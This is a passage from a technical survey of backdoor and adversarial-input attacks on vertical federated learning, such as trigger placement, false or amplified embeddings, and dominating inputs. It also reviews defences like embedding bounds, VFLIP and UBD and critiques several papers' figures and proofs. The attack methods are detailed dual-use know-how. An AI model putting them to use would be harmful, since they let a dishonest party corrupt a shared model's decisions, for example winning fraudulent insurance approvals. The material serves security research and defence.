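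### Triggers in the input

Gradient replacement hides the trigger from the top model. Most later attacks instead try to train the top model to respond to the trigger by adding it to records that already belong to the target class.

If the attacker places the trigger in its features, the top model receives only what the bottom model makes of it. Suppose the bottom model computes a single number

$$e=\max(0,\ 3x_1+x_2-2)$$

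from two features between 0 and 1, and the trigger raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1. For a customer with $x_1=0.9$, the embedding rises from 0.7 to 1.7. For one with $x_1=0.2$, it is 0 with or without the trigger, so the top model cannot detect any difference. Training may change the bottom model until it passes the trigger on more reliably, but a trigger in the input depends on this happening.

The range of possible input values also limits how strong the trigger can be. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a customer cannot take a negative number of steps. The attacker can exceed these limits on its own computer, but an auditor might notice the impossible values. An accomplice who has to produce the trigger in real life cannot exceed them.

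Naseri and colleagues designed their trigger to work on one source class. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, a picture of an aeroplane with the trigger should come out as an automobile. The attacker seeks a bottom model $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\big\|f(x_i^{s}+\delta)-f(x_i^{\tau})\big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where $x_i^s$ is a source-class record, $x_i^\tau$ a target-class record and $\delta$ the trigger. This brings the embeddings of triggered aeroplanes close to those of ordinary automobiles. The attacker also replaces its features for some automobiles with those of triggered aeroplanes. The active party still labels these records "automobile", so the top model learns to give that answer for them.

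Naseri and colleagues describe this replacement inconsistently. In one passage, the attacker puts the altered pictures back among the aeroplanes, which would train the top model to associate the trigger with "aeroplane". In the detailed instructions, the attacker replaces automobiles with the altered pictures, which fits the purpose of the attack.

The attacker chooses where to put the trigger using a saliency map, which shows where small changes to an image most affect a classifier's loss. The attacker computes the map with its own substitute for the top model, then places the trigger over the most sensitive window of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 62% for a randomly placed trigger to 85%.

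On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two parties each held half of every image. On the advertising dataset Criteo, each held half of the numerical features, and the trigger changed half of the attacker's features to a value outside their usual range. Main-task accuracy without an attack was 81% on CIFAR-10, 74% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on Criteo. The next table gives results for different poisoning budgets.

| Poisoning budget | CIFAR-10: success / main-task accuracy | CIFAR-100: success / main-task accuracy | Criteo: success / main-task accuracy |
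|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% / 70% | 84% / 60% | 88% / 63% |
| 10% | 85% / 77% | 78% / 70% | 79% / 67% |
| 5% | 72% / 80% | 64% / 71% | 70% / 73% |
| 1% | 61% / 81% | 47% / 73% | 58% / 74% |

According to the instructions, the budget is a share of the target class, not of the whole training set. A budget of 10% on CIFAR-10 would then mean 500 images, or 1% of the training set. However, the same budget lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by four percentage points, even though the source and target classes together make up only 2% of the images. Either the budget refers to a larger set of records, or the changes to the bottom model also damage its embeddings of other classes.

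The success rates also lack a baseline. Criteo has only two classes and the model misclassifies 29% of its ordinary records, so some triggered records would probably receive the attacker's answer even if the trigger did nothing. The same problem affects a variant in which the attacker picks the two classes whose embeddings are closest. With a 5% budget on CIFAR-10, switching to dogs and cats raised the success rate from 72% to 84%, but even without a trigger, a model is more likely to confuse dogs with cats than less similar classes.

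Xuan and colleagues wanted a trigger that works on records of every class. They found that adding it to target-class records was not enough, because the top model could keep relying on the records' ordinary features instead of the trigger. Their attacker therefore replaces its own features for each of these records with those of a random other record in the same batch, then adds the trigger.

In the insurance example, the wearable maker would replace a low-risk customer's activity data with another customer's and add the trigger to it. Once it has done this for many low-risk customers, their activity data has nothing in common except the trigger, so the top model is more likely to link the trigger to the low-risk label.

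Xuan and colleagues tested this with two parties and poisoned 1% of the training records. Each party held the left or right half of every CIFAR-10 or ImageNet picture, one part of every IMDB film review, and some of each patient's tissue images from the breast-cancer dataset BHI. The trigger was a white square in the images and an extra word in the reviews. The top model was a single linear layer.

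| Dataset | Main-task accuracy: no attack → attack | Success rate: trigger only → features also replaced | Success rate of gradient replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% → 80.7% | 46% → 95% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 79.6% → 79.5% | 44% → 93% | 19% |
| BHI | 91.9% → 89.5% | 88% → 99% | 99% |
| IMDB | 85.6% → 85.0% | 63% → 99% | 52% |

Replacing the features made the largest difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradient replacement matched the new attack only on BHI. On IMDB, which has two classes, gradient replacement reached 52%, about what a useless trigger would achieve if half of the test reviews already belonged to the target class. It also lowered main-task accuracy more than the new attack did, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to the random vectors. They also say that gradient replacement ignores the influence of the other party's features and that its success depends heavily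 on which target-class record the attacker knows.

The attack's success rate fell once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the training set. Xuan and colleagues suggest that when too many of the attacker's features are wrong, the top model learns to rely on clean features that still match the labels, including those of the honest party.

### Triggers in the embedding

An attacker can avoid the bottom model by adding the trigger to its output. If $e=f(x)$ is the ordinary embedding, Bai and colleagues' attacker submits

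$$\hat e=e+E,\qquad E=M\otimes(\beta\Delta)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for each embedding entry that the attacker wants to change and 0 for the others, and $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. The pattern $\Delta=(+\delta,+\delta,-\delta,-\delta,\dots)$ alternates between two positive and two negative values. The value $\delta$ is the average standard deviation, across all records, of the entries selected by the mask, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the trigger.

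For example, suppose four of the entries each have a standard deviation of 2. With the default $\beta=0.4$, the attacker adds $(0.8, 0.8, -0.8, -0.8)$ to them. In the earlier one-number example, adding 0.8 to the embedding changes it from 0.7 to 1.5 for one customer and from 0 to 0.8 for the other, so the trigger always reaches the top model.

Limits on valid inputs, such as the rule that a step count cannot be negative, do not apply to embeddings. A negative number in an embedding may be ordinary, and the attacker's bottom model alone determines what the numbers mean. The active party cannot recompute the embedding, because it has neither the features nor the bottom model, but it can still look for statistical outliers. To avoid standing out, the attacker puts the trigger in the entries that vary most between records, where a shift of 0.4 standard deviations is small compared with the usual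 variation.

The attacker adds the trigger to target-class records during training, and the top model learns to associate a shift in the trigger's direction with the target class. To help the trigger work under different conditions, the attacker randomly leaves out part of it for each poisoned record and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2. At prediction time, it applies the full, unscaled trigger. Before the attack starts, it raises its own learning rate, as in active label inference.

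Bai and colleagues tested this with two parties that each held half of the features. They poisoned 1% of the records and used a three-layer top model. For comparison, they also tested a trigger that overwrote part of the embedding with five fixed numbers. The attacker found the target-class records in the same way for both triggers. CINIC-10 is another image dataset with ten classes, and the last two rows show results for tabular financial datasets with two classes.

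| Dataset | Success rate: fixed numbers → added trigger | Main-task accuracy with added trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% → 100% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.7% → 98.7% | 76.9% |
| ImageNette | 32.4% → 92.8% | 71.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 64.6% → 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 59.4% → 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 92.3% → 100% | 78.4% |

The gap does not show that adding a pattern is always better than overwriting part of the embedding, because only the added trigger had the random changes, and it may also have covered more entries. The added trigger needed at least 16 of the embedding's 64 entries to be reliable on every dataset.

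Bai and colleagues write that the attack lowers main-task accuracy by less than 1%, but in their test of side effects, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.3% to 77.7%. On some other datasets accuracy rose slightly, so part of the difference may be chance.

Triggers placed in the input worked nearly as well as those added to the embedding. On CIFAR-10, an input trigger of size 3 succeeded 99.7% of the time. On ImageNette, which has larger pictures, the success rate was 42% at size 14 and 99% at size 42. The bottom model can therefore weaken a trigger, but an attacker who is free to enlarge it can often compensate.

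In *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues propose one framework for backdoors in both spaces, with an emphasis on stealth. They too assume that the attacker cannot access labels and can manipulate only its local representations.

An embedding trigger becomes less effective as the attacker's share of the features shrinks. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98.7% with two parties and 98.6% with four, but 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. Label inference also became less accurate, so the attacker added more of its triggers to the wrong records. On Give-Me-Some-Credit, the success rate fell to 66% with six parties, which is low for a two-class task.

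Naseri and colleagues report a 77% success rate on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten parties. They raised the poisoning budget to 20% and used classes with similar embeddings, so their result does not contradict the decline that Bai and colleagues found. Naseri and colleagues write in one place that adding parties does not reduce the success rate and in another that it does.

### Several parties acting together

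An attacker that controls more than one party can divide the trigger among them. Naseri and colleagues tried this in a federation of ten parties. They cut a 5 × 5 trigger into pieces of 5 × 3 and 5 × 2 pixels and gave one piece to each of two malicious parties. The two inferred labels separately, voted on the results and then poisoned their own features.

With the trigger split across two parts of the input, the success rate was 78.2%, compared with 77.1% for one malicious party with the whole trigger. Main-task accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 77.5%. As in the early experiments on split triggers in horizontal systems, two things changed at once. The attacker divided the trigger and also controlled two parts of the input instead of one. The difference of about one percentage point in the success rate is too small to show that either change helped.

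Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, consider federations of many small devices. In one example, several sensors each observe part of a scene, and an attacker who controls some of them wants the joint model to classify a car as a truck. A single sensor may see little except background, so the compromised sensors share their data over their own network. Each can communicate with its neighbours, but not necessarily with all the other compromised sensors.

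The attackers select the records to poison before federated training begins, without using gradients from the active party. However, they need labels for a small set of records, typically less than 1%.

1. Each attacker combines its own features with those of its neighbours.
2. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a short code and reconstructs the record from it. Random codes can also produce new, artificial records.
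3. It uses the labelled records to move the codes of target-class records closer together and those of other classes further away.
4. It trains a classifier on the codes and lists the unlabelled records that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class.
5. One attacker collects the lists and keeps the records that enough of them contain.

The third step uses a triplet loss, which compares a target-class record $a$ with another target-class record $p$ and a record $n$ from a different class:

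$$\max\big(d(a,p)^2-d(a,n)^2+\kappa,\ 0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two codes and $\kappa$ is the required margin. If the squared distance is 1 within the target class and 1.5 to the other class, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches 0 once the second squared distance exceeds the first by at least 1. Training concentrates on the hardest cases, which are the farthest record of the same class and the nearest record of another.

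Lee and colleagues call the vote a majority vote, but the printed rule is stricter when the number of attackers is odd. A record must appear on more than $\lceil |A|/2\rceil$ of the lists, where $|A|$ is the number of attackers. With five attackers, a record needs four votes instead of three. This makes wrong selections less likely but leaves fewer records to poison.

During federated training, the attackers exchange embeddings and gradients as usual. In the records they have selected, they replace their features with artificial ones that resemble the target class, and add the trigger. The trigger is a bright patch with a dark cross, and an intensity setting makes the patch more prominent. The attackers can split one large trigger among themselves, each adding the part that falls within its own features, in which case some may add nothing. Alternatively, each attacker can add a small trigger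 at a random position, with the small triggers together covering the same area as the large one. The random positions prevent the top model from associating the trigger with one location.

Xuan and colleagues used features from random classes so that only the trigger matched the label. Lee and colleagues instead give their artificial features the general appearance of the target class. This should damage the main task less, but it also leaves other features from which the top model can recognise the class. Lee and colleagues expect the top model to rely on the trigger anyway, because the artificial records are varied and the trigger is bright.

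Training normally approaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. Lee and colleagues also prove that if the attackers disturb the gradients by a limited amount, training may stop short of that point, leaving a gap proportional to the disturbance. This result describes the possible harm to training, not how often the trigger works. They expect the disturbance to grow when the attackers' network has more connections, but the theorem assumes a limit on the disturbance and does not derive this relationship.

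In experiments on five image datasets, they report that better-connected attackers had higher success rates. They also report a success rate 30% higher than those of the attacks by Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues, at comparable main-task accuracy. Those two attacks were designed mainly for a single malicious party, so part of the improvement may come from pooling features, which the earlier attacks could perhaps also do.

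## Adversarial inputs at prediction time in a vertical system

A passive party may not need to plant a backdoor, because the top model uses its embedding in every prediction. If the wearable maker wants the insurer to approve a high-risk applicant, it can train honestly and send a false embedding when that person applies.

### An input that settles the outcome

Suppose the healthcare centre sends a single number $e_1$, the wearable maker sends $e_2$, and the insurer approves an applicant if

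$$e_1 + 1.5\,e_2 - 1 > 0$$

An applicant in poor health has $e_1=-2$ and an honest $e_2$ of 0.5. The score is −2.25, so the insurer refuses. If the wearable maker sends 2.5 instead, the score rises to 0.75 and the insurer approves.

A healthier applicant with $e_1=0$ and the same honest $e_2$ scores −0.25 and is also refused. Sending 1 instead raises this applicant's score to 0.5, which is enough for approval. The same false value would give the applicant in poor health a score of −1.5, so it works only for some people. If $e_1$ never falls below −2, any $e_2$ above 2 leads to approval whatever the health records contain. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call such an input an adversarial dominating input.

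The insurer can remove the dominating input by capping $e_2$ at 1. The wearable maker can then add at most 1.5 to the score, so it cannot win approval for anyone whose $e_1$ is −0.5 or lower. It can still change the decision in borderline cases, such as that of the healthier applicant. The cap also lowers the scores of honest applicants whose true $e_2$ is above 1.

### Dominating inputs in trained models

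Pang and colleagues looked for dominating inputs in logistic regression, in neural networks with a top model, and in a system that answers questions about pictures. Their formal definition requires the output to stay almost constant when the other party's data changes:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_B}\big[f(x_A^*,x_B)\big]\le\epsilon$$

where $x_A^*$ is the attacker's input and $x_B$ is the other party's. To see how this can happen, suppose the insurer uses logistic regression, which turns a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $e_2=2.5$, the probability of approval is 68% for the applicant in poor health and 94% for the healthier one, so the health data still matters. With $e_2=10$, it is above 99.99% for both.

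The paper presents a proof that a dominating input exists for every $\epsilon$, but this cannot hold for every model without further conditions. If the top model gave the wearable maker's embedding a weight of zero, nothing the wearable maker sent would affect the prediction.

In their experiments, Pang and colleagues count an input as dominating if the joint prediction is the attacker's chosen label for at least 95% of the other party's test records, or 99% in a stricter version. An ordinary input might pass the 95% test if the attacker wants approval and the insurer already approves 97 of every 100 applicants.

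The attacker needs to see the joint predictions and have a few examples of the other party's inputs, but it does not need that party's model or training data. Pang and colleagues suggest that it could get the examples from accomplices. In the insurance case, a handful of customers would give ordinary data to the healthcare centre and tell the wearable maker what they had submitted. On MNIST, 20 images were enough to produce inputs that dominated 95% of the other party's test images. The attack can also work if the attacker knows only the range of the other party's values.

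The attacker then adjusts its input step by step:

1. It pairs its current input with one of the accomplices' records and obtains the joint prediction.
2. It estimates how the output depends on its own features and on the other party's. Since it has no gradients, it compares predictions for slightly different inputs.
3. It changes its own input to make the target label more likely and the other party's influence smaller.
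4. It moves on to the next record, and stops when the input dominates the desired share of them.

In a bounded version, the attacker keeps each change within the feature's variance in ordinary data. This makes the input harder to notice but less likely to dominate.

A party can profit just from reducing the other party's influence. Some federations pay each participant according to how much its data contributed to a prediction, so a party that dominates the outcome collects most of the payment.

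Pang and colleagues compared their method with universal adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, these perturbations fooled the model about 90% of the time, but none of the attacker's perturbed inputs dominated 95% of the other party's images. With the new method, 33.9% of the attacker's inputs did. An attacker may need only one such input, because it works with almost any record. However, an active party could notice the same embedding arriving for several applicants.

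The practical obstacle is the number of joint predictions the attack needs. Pang and colleagues stress that the accomplices' records can be chosen in advance, so the attacker does not have to keep sending new records. But the attacker's own input changes at every step, and each change requires another joint prediction on the same few people.

### Hijacking with replayed and generated embeddings

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker that manipulates its embedding directly. In the basic setting, the attacker trains honestly and sees the joint model's class probabilities. Qiu and colleagues consider this access realistic because a passive party may use the predictions itself, or need them to work out its share of the payment.

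In the replay attack, the party looks for records that the model assigns to the target class with high confidence and stores its own embeddings for them. When the applicant it wants to help comes up, it sends a stored embedding in place of the true one. Every replayed embedding is genuine, which makes the attack hard to detect. The generation attack searches for an embedding with a stronger effect. It minimises

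$$\max_{c\ne\tau}p_c - p_\tau$$

the gap between the most probable other class and the target class $\tau$. The attacker changes one number in the embedding by a small amount in each direction, compares the two predictions and moves that number the better way. In the insurance example, sending $e_2=0.51$ and then $e_2=0.49$ would change the score by 0.03. Dividing by the difference of 0.02 gives 1.5, the weight that the insurer's model assigns to the wearable maker. The attacker can thus find the right direction without seeing the top model.

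People can rarely apply for a loan many times in a row, so the attacker has to prepare the embedding beforehand on other records. Qiu and colleagues found it too hard to make one embedding that works for everybody, so they made one for each pair of original and target classes, with a limit of 300 iterations.

The experiments used two-party systems on tabular data, text and images, with the attacker holding from 10% to 90% of the features. On data about company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed more than half of the features. When the attacker held exactly half of each CIFAR-10 image, the generation attack succeeded almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the replay attack. On a dataset of facial expressions, the success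 rate reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the features.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that tables and text are easier to attack because each party holds complete attributes or words, whereas half a picture may not contain a complete object. The number of classes may also matter, since the three easiest tasks each had only two classes. The printed formula for the success rate counts as a success every test record that receives the target label, including any that already belong to that class. If the experiments used this formula as printed, an attack with no effect could score about 50% on balanced two-class data.

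The attacker can also add a fixed pattern to its embeddings for 1% of the target-class records during training. This makes the model more sensitive to that pattern, so the attack becomes partly a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, adding the pattern raised the success rate of the generation attack to more than 90%.

### Choosing which parties to corrupt

An attacker who can tamper with several but not all parties' messages must also choose which parties to target. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an outside attacker who intercepts embeddings sent to the active party. This attacker can corrupt at most $C$ of the $M$ connections at a time and does not know any of the models, but sees the returned predictions.

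The attack consists of two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best perturbation $\eta$ for a given choice of connections. The attacker adds $n$ random noise vectors $\delta_j$ to the current perturbation, observes the loss $L$ for each, and estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla_\eta L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\,L(\eta+\sigma\delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Noise vectors that raise the loss get more weight in the sum, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction. It keeps each change within a fraction $\beta$ of the range of values in the embeddings, so that a simple check on their size does not reveal the attack.

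The outer problem is to choose which connections to corrupt. With seven parties and two corrupted connections there are 21 possible pairs, and with 28 parties and three corrupted connections there are 3,276 combinations. Yao and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each combination is one machine, or arm, and its reward is the attack success rate on a batch of records.

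A standard solution is Thompson sampling. For each arm $k$, the attacker tracks the average success rate so far, $\hat\mu_k$, and the number of attempts, $n_k$. In every round, it draws a number for each arm from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and variance $1/(n_k+1)$, and plays the arm with the highest number. Arms with few attempts have a wide distribution, so the attacker still plays them sometimes.

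Yao and colleagues add a rule that excludes weak arms. After each attempt with an arm, the attacker notes that arm's best success rate so far, and $\hat\varphi_k$ is the average of these notes. The arm remains in the running only if

$$\hat\varphi_k \ge \hat\mu_{\text{best}}$$

where $\hat\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average among the arms that have had at least an equal share of the attempts. Suppose this is 0.70. An arm with success rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 has running bests of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.80, so it stays. An arm with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 averages only 0.43, and the attacker ignores it for now. The rule takes effect after a warm-up period of plain Thompson sampling.

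The paper gives an upper bound for the regret, which is the total success lost over $T$ rounds compared with playing the best arm every time:

$$D\,O(\log T)+(N-D)\,O(1)$$

Here $N$ is the number of arms, and $D$ is the number of arms whose expected best result is at least as good as the best arm's average. Under plain Thompson sampling, the loss from every inferior arm can grow with $\log T$. However, the printed proof has a gap. One step is valid only if an upper bound on a probability is below 1, but the paper's formula for that bound always gives a value above 2 when success rates lie between 0 and 1. The theorem may still be true.

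The experiments support the method independently of the theorem. Yao and colleagues divided six datasets among six to ten parties and usually let the attacker corrupt two connections. Attacks aimed at a particular label succeeded 38% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. The choice of connections made a large difference, and the new rule found the best pair faster than plain Thompson sampling. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, seven parties each held a strip of the picture. After 140 rounds, an attacker using the new rule had settled on the two outermost strips, while one using plain Thompson sampling was still trying other pairs. With a warm-up of only 20 rounds, the attacker settled on a worse pair.

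The attacker could submit each record up to 2,000 times. Yao and colleagues explain that systems allow repeated queries because embeddings can get lost in transmission, but an insurer would be unlikely to assess the same applicant 2,000 times without investigating. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* raises this objection to most attacks of this type, which require queries, complete test records or labelled images from the training domain. It proposes crafting the inputs on a substitute model instead, in the hope that they transfer to the real one.

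### The triggerless attack

The attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?* needs no queries. The party follows the protocol during training and keeps a copy of its embeddings from the last epoch. Using at least one labelled record per class, it groups the embeddings by class and then prepares a false embedding:

$$\tilde e = \eta\,\bar e_\tau + \delta$$

The vector $\bar e_\tau$ is the centre of the target class's embeddings, $\eta$ is an amplification factor, and $\delta$ is random noise that makes each false embedding slightly different. At prediction time, the party sends the false embedding $\tilde e$ in place of the true one. It can do this for any record, or only for records that seem to belong to a chosen source class.

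The amplification compensates for the honest parties' influence. In the insurance example, if low-risk customers have an average $e_2$ of 0.9, sending 0.9 would not be enough to get the applicant in poor health rated low-risk. With $\eta=3$, the wearable maker sends 2.7, which is a dominating input. In the experiments, the best factor was slightly above the ratio of honest passive parties to attackers. Factors more than twice that ratio usually made the attack worse.

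With four passive parties and one labelled record per class, the success rate was 94.0% on MNIST, 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on CINIC-10. It was 100% on the advertising dataset Criteo with three passive parties, but this figure means little because three backdoor attacks also scored above 99.8% there, and nearly all of the model's ordinary errors already appear to have been predictions of the target class.

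The backdoor attacks did far worse on the image datasets. The trigger designed by Bai and colleagues succeeded only 7.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, although they had reported 98.6% with four parties. The difference may come from label inference. All the attacks in the new comparison identified only about 21% of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly, which suggests that they used the same clustering method. Bai and colleagues' own method was much more accurate, so the comparison probably put their attack at a disadvantage.

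The triggerless attack works even when four out of five inferred labels are wrong, possibly because the false embedding only has to resemble what the top model associates with the target class. A cluster around one known target record may do so even if most of its records belong to other classes. Poor label inference matters more if the attacker wants to change predictions for only one source class, because the attacker will often pick the wrong records. The reported success rate for that version counts only source-class records that the attacker picked, so it leaves out the ones the attacker missed.

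The attack weakens as more parties take part. On MNIST the success rate fell to 70.8% with 28 passive parties, and on CINIC-10 it fell to 54.3% with 32. The abstract describes performance with 32 parties as high, and 54.3% is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but the attack still fails almost half the time.

### Backdoor or adversarial example?

*Is the Trigger Essential?* describes an adversarial attack that exploits a weakness of an unpoisoned model, although it calls the attack a backdoor. The attacker trains exactly as an honest party would, and the paper notes that the decision boundaries are the same as after benign training. *VTarbel* (2025) also distinguishes backdoors planted in training from adversarial attacks on test inputs, and it places the work of Pang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues in the second group.

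The attack is not a backdoor, because the attacker only records embeddings during training, which does not change the model. A client in a horizontal system also keeps what it received in training and uses it to compute adversarial examples. The attacker ends up with a pattern that it can reuse on many records, much like a trigger, but universal perturbations and dominating inputs are also reusable. The false embedding can be far from the true one, which is unusual for an adversarial example, but the size of the change matters little when nobody else sees the true embedding.

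The paper also claims to be the first to observe that a vertical attack does not require a trigger. However, the replay attack of 2022 already worked without one, using a party that behaved honestly during training and later substituted embeddings from the target class. The newer attack adds amplification and noise, and it needs a few labelled records instead of access to the model's predictions.

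Some variants also interfere with training. When the attacker alone added three layers to its bottom model, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.1% to 99.9%. In a separate test, raising the attacker's learning rate to 100 times that of the other parties increased the success rate from 51% to 98%. Both changes influence the joint model in the attacker's favour, although neither plants a trigger. *HASSLE* (2025) optimises a false embedding during training, using the gradients returned when the attacker submits it for target-class records. Each submission improves the embedding and also trains the top model to associate it with the target label, so this attack is part adversarial example and part backdoor.

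The classification matters in practice because defences that target poisoned training data or backdoored neurons have nothing to detect after honest training. Two such defences, anti-backdoor learning and adversarial neuron pruning, left the triggerless attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 84%. Marvell, which adds noise to gradients to hide labels, reduced it only to 78%.

### Bounding embeddings

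*Is the Trigger Essential?* also tests a defence that resembles the cap in the insurance example. Once training has stabilised, the active party records the length of each party's longest embedding. At prediction time, it replaces any embedding that exceeds this limit. The table shows the attack success rate with four passive parties.

| Dataset | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
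| MNIST | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 36.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 62.8% |

The paper attributes the weaker results on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 to the greater variety of their embeddings. If some honest embeddings are very long, the limit is high enough to allow amplification.

These figures are for an attacker that does not adapt to the limit. A party that expected the check could shorten its false embeddings to just below the limit. It could also raise the limit by sending a few very long embeddings late in training, although that would break the protocol. The active party could ignore the longest training embeddings when it sets the limit, but it would then flag more honest ones. A limit on length also cannot stop the replay attack, because a replayed embedding is no longer than an honest one. In two-party systems, the attacker may not need amplification.

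### Cross-checking parties

The active party could instead check whether the parties' embeddings are consistent, but some disagreement is normal because the parties collaborate precisely to combine different data. If the healthcare centre's data suggests that an applicant can barely walk, an embedding from another party that is typical of a marathon runner should arouse suspicion. *Is the Trigger Essential?* argues that there is no common standard for comparing parties with different features and bottom models, and that several parties might collude. Qiu and colleagues point out that with only two parties, the active party cannot tell which one is lying, and they report that two-party systems are the most common kind.

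A more flexible approach is to learn which embeddings normally occur. Yao and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct honest embeddings, then gave the top model the reconstruction instead of the original at prediction time. The autoencoder tends to turn an unusual embedding into a more typical one, which removes much of the perturbation. In tests on Fashion-MNIST with small perturbations and an attacker who wanted any wrong answer, this lowered the attack's success rate by 35% to 72%.

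They also tested two defences that do not examine the embeddings. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the embeddings 100 times and takes a majority vote over the predictions. Dropout disables random parts of the top model during training, so that it relies less on any single input. Both had only a marginal effect on the small perturbations. All three defences reduced the success of larger perturbations aimed at a particular label, but none stopped the attack completely. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that dropout and input transformations gave limited protection against hijacking and usually made the model less accurate.

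### Restricting what the attacker can learn

An active party can make the search for a false embedding harder by returning only its decision, or nothing at all, and by refusing to assess the same record repeatedly. Yao and colleagues found that their attack generally succeeded more often when allowed more queries, so a strict limit on queries should weaken it. Authenticating messages would stop an outsider from altering them in transit, but would not stop a party from sending a false embedding itself.

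Withholding predictions does not protect against the triggerless attack, which does not use them. It does remove the feedback that Qiu and colleagues' basic attacks rely on, but they also describe a variant that trains a substitute model on about 1% of the labels and poisons training as well.

Before deployment, the parties can search for dominating inputs together. Pang and colleagues adapted fuzz testing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to find faults. The tester alters one party's input, and the other parties report a single number that indicates how much their data still affects the prediction. The tester keeps the inputs that lower this number and alters them further. Pang and colleagues found 2,320 dominating inputs this way in 92 hours. An insurer can use such a test to learn how much influence each partner has before relying on the model, but the partners must report their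 numbers honestly.

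## How vertical backdoors and defences perform under common test conditions

An insurer that suspects the wearable maker of planting a backdoor cannot just remove that company's embedding, $e_2$, from the model. Suppose, as before, that the insurer approves an applicant if $e_1+1.5\,e_2-1>0$. An applicant with $e_1=0.5$ and an honest $e_2=0.9$ scores 0.85 and is approved. Without $e_2$, the same applicant scores −0.5 and is refused. The remaining weight and the threshold only work together with the missing embedding, so the insurer would have to retrain the system on fewer features. If the suspicion was wrong, the insurer would also have needlessly lost an honest partner's data.

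A horizontal server can leave a suspicious update out of one round with little harm. Because a vertical system can't do this, Zhao and colleagues argue that a vertical defence should both detect a trigger and restore the prediction that the record would have received without it.

### Defences designed for vertical systems

Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, exploit a difference between training and prediction. A passive party cannot change labels, so in training it adds its trigger to records of the target class. At prediction time it adds the trigger to records of other classes. The triggered embedding then appears next to honest embeddings that it never accompanied in training. VFLIP looks for such combinations:

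1. After training, the active party takes all parties' embeddings from the last epoch. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct one party's embedding from those of all the others, and also from that of a single other party.
2. For each new record, it reconstructs party $i$'s embedding $h_i$ from party $j$'s alone and measures the error $s_{j\to i}=\|\hat h_{j\to i}-h_i\|$.
3. Party $j$ counts as a vote against party $i$ if the error exceeds $\mu_i+\rho\,\sigma_i$. Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in training, and $\rho$ is usually 2.
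4. If the votes against party $i$ exceed half the number of parties, the active party discards $h_i$. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the embeddings from the remaining ones, and the top model uses the reconstruction.

The rule as printed discards an embedding only if more than half of all parties vote to discard it, and no party votes on itself. With four parties, all three others must therefore vote to discard the embedding, and with two, nothing is ever discarded because there is only one vote. The method also assumes that fewer than half of the parties are malicious.

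Cho and colleagues tested four parties with one attacker and eight parties with three, using the attacks of Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues. They report that VFLIP cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Depending on the dataset, main-task accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with four parties and 2.6 to 3.9 with eight. They also tested an attacker who knows about VFLIP and adds triggers to some records of other classes in the last epoch, so that VFLIP's autoencoder learns to accept them. This helped the attacker only slightly and weakened the backdoor.

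*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, presents UBD, a defence that estimates the trigger and retrains the top model to ignore it. For each class, the active party takes the training records that the model classifies correctly and splits their embeddings into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned and estimates the trigger by subtracting the average embedding of clean validation records of that class from the cluster's average. If the suspected records average $(1.2, 0.9)$ and the clean ones $(0.4, 0.9)$, the estimated trigger is $(0.8, 0)$.

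The active party adds each estimated trigger to validation records of other classes and presumes that the class whose trigger changes the most predictions is the target. It then retrains the top model to predict the true class even when that trigger is present. In two-party tests on four datasets, this defence lowered the success rate of Bai and colleagues' attack from over 99% to between 0% and 5.7%.

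UBD may not work quite as intended. On CINIC-10, its clustering caught 53% of poisoned records and wrongly flagged 44% of clean ones, which is little better than guessing. The attack's success rate still fell from 99.9% to 5.7%, and retraining on clean records may explain much of that drop. UBD also needs about 5% of the data as a clean validation set. The active party can check the labels of those records, but not whether the attacker manipulated the embeddings it sent for them.

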